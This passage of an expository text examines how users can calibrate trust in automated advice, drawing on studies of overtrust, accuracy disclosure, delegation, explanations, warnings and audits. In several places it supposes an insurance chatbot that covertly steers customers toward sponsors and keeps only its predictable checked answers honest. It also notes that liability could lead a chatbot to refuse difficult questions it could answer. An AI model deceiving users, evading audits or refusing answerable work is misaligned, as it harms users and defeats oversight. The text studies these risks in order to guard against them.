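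One might also expect no effect in experiments like these, because in the Yamagishis' account trust matters when a partner could gain by harming the truster. A robot that identifies symbols or a program that classifies faces gains nothing from a wrong answer, so a participant's opinion of human nature does little to help her judge its advice. A fairer test would give the Yamagishis' questionnaire to people who take advice from a chatbot that may be serving a sponsor, and compare how often high and low scorers expect the chatbot to put the sponsor first.

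## How can users of automated advice match their trust to the evidence?

Nadia, who uses a chatbot for the paperwork on her flat in Lisbon, cannot check its translations herself, but she can pay a professional translator to check some. If she picks 20 translations at random and the translator finds no serious mistake in any, she has good evidence that the chatbot translates well, though it could still make more mistakes than she might think.

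### What an error-free record warrants

Let *e* be the share of letters that the chatbot gets badly wrong. If its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that *n* checks find none is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 5%, 20 checks would find nothing 36% of the time, so Nadia's clean record hardly counts against that rate. With an error rate of 14%, they would find nothing only 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, an error rate stays plausible unless it would make the record rarer than that, so the highest plausible rate is

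*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a handful of checks, this is close to 3/*n*, which is easier to work out.

| Clean checks | Highest plausible error rate | 3/*n* | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 20% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The last column shows the chance a user should give to a mistake in the next letter if she began by treating every error rate as equally likely. After *n* clean checks, that chance is 1/(*n* + 2). Nadia should therefore expect about one bad translation in 22, though the true rate could be three times as high.

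Whether she can stop checking depends on the stakes, as it did with the contract. If a mistake would cost her £1,000 and the translator charges £30 a letter, she should keep paying for checks while the chance of a mistake is above 3%. If the checks keep finding no mistakes, and she considers only the current letter, she can stop after 32 checks.

All this assumes that the letters she checked resemble the ones she will rely on. Twenty routine payment reminders are weak evidence of how well the chatbot would translate a letter about a legal dispute.

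### The cat and the feeding robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied how trust grows during a run of successes. They asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and, if it had not, call relatives for help. The robot worked for three weeks and then failed three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant took the jungle trip on all three days.

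| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks made that week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Sixty-four of the 110 cats died. Participants saw the feeding results only on days when they checked, so by the end of the third week they had seen an average of eight successful feedings, not 21. Most of the rise in trust came in the first week, after about three checks. Three checks without a failure are too few to rule out a robot that fails more often than it works.

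Skipping checks was not obviously foolish, however. Even if the robot missed 10% of feedings, the chance of it missing three given days in a row would be only 1 in 1,000 if the misses were independent. But a machine that jams tends to stay jammed, and a run of successes is poor evidence of how long a fault would last. Participants could have protected the cat without knowing how reliable the robot was. The cat could survive two missed feedings, so checking every second day would have caught any fault in time. That takes three or four checks a week, and participants made fewer than that from the second week on.

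They also gave little lasting weight to other evidence. Before the trip, half of them watched a video in which the robot botched the food. Their trust averaged 3.5 at first, compared with 6.5 among those who saw it succeed, but a week later the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. Good or bad customer reviews made even less difference, and neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked. Yet counting the failure in the video as one of nine trials raises the highest plausible failure rate after eight clean checks from 31% to 43%.

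Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the design unfair, since anyone might come to trust a machine that kept working. The cat was also imaginary, while the boredom of the drive was at least partly real. They suggest that designers could build in small, harmless failures to keep users from becoming complacent, but admit that this would inconvenience users and damage the maker's reputation. The failures would also mislead people about the machine's reliability, leading some to reject good advice.

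### Why a clean record is weak evidence of good will

Checks can reveal an adviser's aims only if those aims affect the answers checked. Clara's insurance chatbot named the best policy 90% of the time when no insurer had paid the website, and 40% of the time when one had. Suppose Clara thinks she is equally likely to be using this chatbot or an unbiased one that names the best policy 90% of the time whether or not an insurer has paid.

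| What Clara finds | Chance with the biased chatbot | Chance with the unbiased chatbot | Probability that hers is unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 answers right out of 5, no sponsor involved | 59% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 answers right out of 5, sponsor involved | 1% | 59% | 98% |

Three hundred checks of unsponsored answers would also leave her at 50%, because both chatbots handle those questions equally well. She would learn a great deal about the chatbot's competence but nothing about whose interests it serves. Five checks of sponsored answers would make her almost certain whose interests those are.

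But Clara may not be able to check the answers that matter. If the website's owners can predict which answers anyone will check, they can keep those honest and use the rest to steer customers. Their chatbot then has the same clean record as a benign one, so by Bayes' rule the record should not change her opinion of their good will at all. Ruth and Tom, the two clients who disagreed about financial advisers, came to agree after learning the true character of 100 of them, but two users who disagree about this chatbot's owners could watch it pass 1,000 checks and still disagree just as much. The default expectation that the Yamagishis called general trust could therefore persist for a long time with such a system, since experience would neither support nor correct it.

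Users can better match their trust to the evidence by checking advice at unpredictable times and by focusing on cases where someone else would gain from bad advice. Checking requires a way to find out the right answer, which individual users often lack.

### Telling users how accurate the adviser is

Someone else may already have checked how accurate the advice is and can publish the result. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested the effect of telling people an AI's score, using 545 participants in the United States. They read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them lied. Each participant guessed the real one in five transcripts, then saw the AI's guesses and could keep each of their own or switch to the AI's. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the participant, and half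 of the participants learned this score before deciding. Participants earned $3 if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, score hidden | Switched, score disclosed | Final accuracy, score hidden | Final accuracy, score disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

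When participants did not know the score, they followed all three advisers about equally often. They expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, which was true only of the best adviser. Disclosing the score made them switch less often to the two weaker advisers without significantly reducing their use of the best one, so they missed little good advice.

The benefit to accuracy is less certain. With the worst adviser, people who did not know its score gave final answers that were five percentage points less accurate than their first guesses, while the accuracy of those who knew it stayed the same. But final accuracy was almost the same in both groups, because the uninformed group happened to start out better. Informed participants also had little reason to switch to an adviser with a score of 20%, since a random guess among three contestants is right a third of the time, yet they still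 did so on 14% of transcripts.

Users often have to decide which system to use as well as whether to use one. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and the experimenters replaced the pool after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

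Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was imperfect because a third of the bad systems had tested well and carried a high score. The calculated figures below compare picking at random from the whole pool with picking at random from the high-scoring systems, to show how much a label should help someone who always delegates.

| Bad systems out of ten | High-scoring systems that are good | Expected accuracy without labels | Expected accuracy with labels |
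|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% |

The experimenters assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six bad systems, delegating is therefore a mistake without labels but a good choice with them. With nine bad systems, even a careful user should answer everything herself.

Participants used the labels to pick better systems, but the labels did not change how often they delegated. The labels increased correct answers by about 1.2 per ten decisions when three systems were bad and by about 0.8 when six were. With nine bad systems, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Across the groups with and without labels, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad and still delegated 33% when nine were. They had too little confidence in the pool with three bad systems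 and too much in the pool with nine, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct this.

A final group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty. With this information, they almost stopped relying on bad systems. However, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own judgement, like to stay in control or suspect hidden risks.

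However, users can't tell what a chatbot is designed to achieve from its overall accuracy. A single figure would not show how badly Clara's chatbot does when a sponsor is involved. To help her, the website would have to publish separate figures for sponsored and unsponsored questions, and it has a strong incentive not to. Erlei and colleagues review research in which sellers disclose favourable information and hide the rest.

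### Changing how people use advice

Other remedies give the user no new information about the adviser but try to help her make better use of what she has. In a choice between two answers, rejecting bad advice gains a correct answer and rejecting good advice loses one. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, 100 pieces of advice will include about 90 good ones and 10 bad ones. A user who rejects five of the bad ones gains five correct answers, but she loses that gain if she also rejects five of the good ones. To do better than she would by accepting all the advice, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a bad piece as a good one.

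#### Deciding first

One proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice, so that they think about the problem themselves. Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced overreliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested it again with 300 people, of whom 298 finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions and was wrong about four students. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half answered first and could change their answers after seeing it. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

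Deciding first increased overreliance, raising the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 58%. For example, if people agreed with half of the wrong predictions when they saw them immediately, they would agree with 61% after deciding first. Overall agreement with the AI also rose slightly, though not significantly, so there is no sign that deciding first made people reject more good advice.

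This may have happened because some participants made the same mistake as the AI and then took its prediction as confirmation. The result rests on only four wrong predictions, in an imaginary job with no reward for accuracy. It is weak evidence that deciding first usually does harm, though it is still a good reason not to assume that deciding first helps.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried a variation in which people answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it differed from their answer. The 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. The table shows mistakes as a share of all decisions.

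| Type of mistake | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake unprompted, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Rejected good advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant. The procedure helped people resist wrong advice, but it could not alert those who had independently made the same mistake as the AI. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces overreliance but leads people to reject more good advice. In this experiment, whether people rejected more good advice depends on the measure. Participants rejected about 41% of the good advice they saw when it was shown only after a disagreement, compared with 6% when it was always shown. But the 41% covers only cases in which they already held the opposite view.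 As a share of all decisions, they rejected less good advice than when they always saw it.

Letting people ask for advice had a clearer drawback. In another of the experiments, 80 participants could ask to see the AI's answer when they wanted it, which they did for 26.5% of the pairs. Overall, they did no better than when they always saw it. They tended to follow the advice they had asked for, and they did slightly worse on pairs that the AI had judged correctly, because they often didn't look at its answer.

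#### Explanations

An explanation could help a user reject bad advice if it exposed a mistake she could recognise. Half of Spillner and colleagues' participants saw an explanation listing the three facts about each student that best supported the AI's prediction. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. They increased average reported trust among participants who had decided first (3.34 out of 5, versus 3.20 without explanations) but reduced it among those who had not (3.09 versus 3.25).

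Kokje and colleagues describe earlier results as very mixed. Explanations improved decisions in some studies, made no difference in others, and increased overreliance in others, perhaps because people trust a system more simply for offering one. In a third experiment, with 77 participants, the researchers added a score for how similar the two faces were, shown either always or on request. People who requested the score agreed with the AI less often afterwards and made more mistakes when the AI was right. They had probably requested it because they doubted the advice, and the score did not resolve their doubt.

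These explanations gave users reasons for an answer but little way to test it. Nadia would learn more from a translation that quoted the original deadline and amount, because she could check them against the letter even with poor Portuguese.

#### Instructions to stay sceptical

Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger version in four experiments, with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. Participants sorted 216 images, either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and computer-generated. They did this once alone and, on another day, with advice supposedly from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the beginning and end, but in the middle its accuracy fell in steps to 45%. Both groups of participants read that the AI was good but could make mistakes, and one group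 also read a warning to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

The researchers measured how well people told the two categories apart on a scale where 0 is guessing. Advice raised the average score by 0.89 without the warning and by 0.85 with it. Wrong advice lowered scores by 0.64 among people who had read the warning and by 0.68 among the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When the advice was right, the warned group gained about 0.13 less than the others, a more reliable difference. The warning may have prevented a little overreliance, but it did more harm by leading participants to disregard some good advice.

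A general warning doesn't help people tell good advice from bad, because it applies equally to both. Peters and Scharlau gave their warning only once, before the task. They cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance. A notice that named the kinds of question a system often gets wrong might work better still, because it would give people a reason to be more careful with those answers.

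### Audits, liability and penalties

Unlike these remedies, audits and penalties can give the owners of Clara's website a reason to treat her well, and so provide what the Yamagishis call assurance. Suppose an insurer pays the website £40 for every customer it steers to a poor policy. An auditor examines one recommendation in 50 and detects half of the steering in those it examines, so it catches one steered case in 100. A fine of *F* then costs the website an average of 0.01 × *F* per steered customer, which makes steering unprofitable if *F* is above £4,000. Clara can then expect honest recommendations without having to judge the owners' character.

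An auditor can also draw 300 sponsored questions at random, pay experts to find the best policy for each, and publish the result for every customer. Clara cannot do this herself because the cost would be far too high for one person choosing home insurance, but it would be small when spread over 100,000 customers.

Erlei and colleagues review research on third-party checks that is encouraging but mostly concerns products simpler than automated advice. Prominently displayed hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner restaurants. Public report cards in health care influenced providers and patients, but also gave providers a reason to select patients who would help them score well. Similarly, a company that knows how auditors will test its chatbot could improve only its answers to the test questions. Auditors therefore need to pose as ordinary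 customers or examine real conversations afterward.

Liability can also reduce what the user stands to lose. Ruth, who was 69% sure of her financial adviser, turned down his advice when she stood to gain 10 or lose 30. If a court would make him repay 20 of the 30, she would need to be only 50% sure instead of 75%, so her 69% would be enough to follow the advice. But to be repaid, she would have to discover the harm and prove it. Clara may never find out that a better policy existed. She most needs protection from harm like this, which she can't easily detect, but liability protects her least against it unless an auditor finds the problem.

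These arrangements can replace a belief in the owners' good will, but users still need to believe that the system is competent. An honest company may still run a chatbot that confuses two kinds of flood cover. Liability gives the company a reason to fix such mistakes and to look for harmful tendencies that training produced by accident, but a fine cannot make it correct a tendency that nobody has noticed. Liability may also deprive users of good advice, because a company that pays for every bad answer and earns little extra from a good one has reason to make its chatbot refuse difficult questions, including many it would have answered correctly.

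Clara must now also rely on auditors to know enough about insurance to recognise a poor recommendation, and on a regulator to collect the fine. If the website chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor gains by overlooking faults, and Clara is as uncertain about the auditor as she was about the website. Penalties for careless auditors would help, but somebody has to impose those too. At some point she must rely on an institution's good will, or on outsiders who can check its work.

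Clara may also mistake incentives for good character, as players did in Terai and colleagues' repeated game. If years of honest recommendations under audit convince her that the website's owners are decent people, she may keep following their advice after the audits stop.
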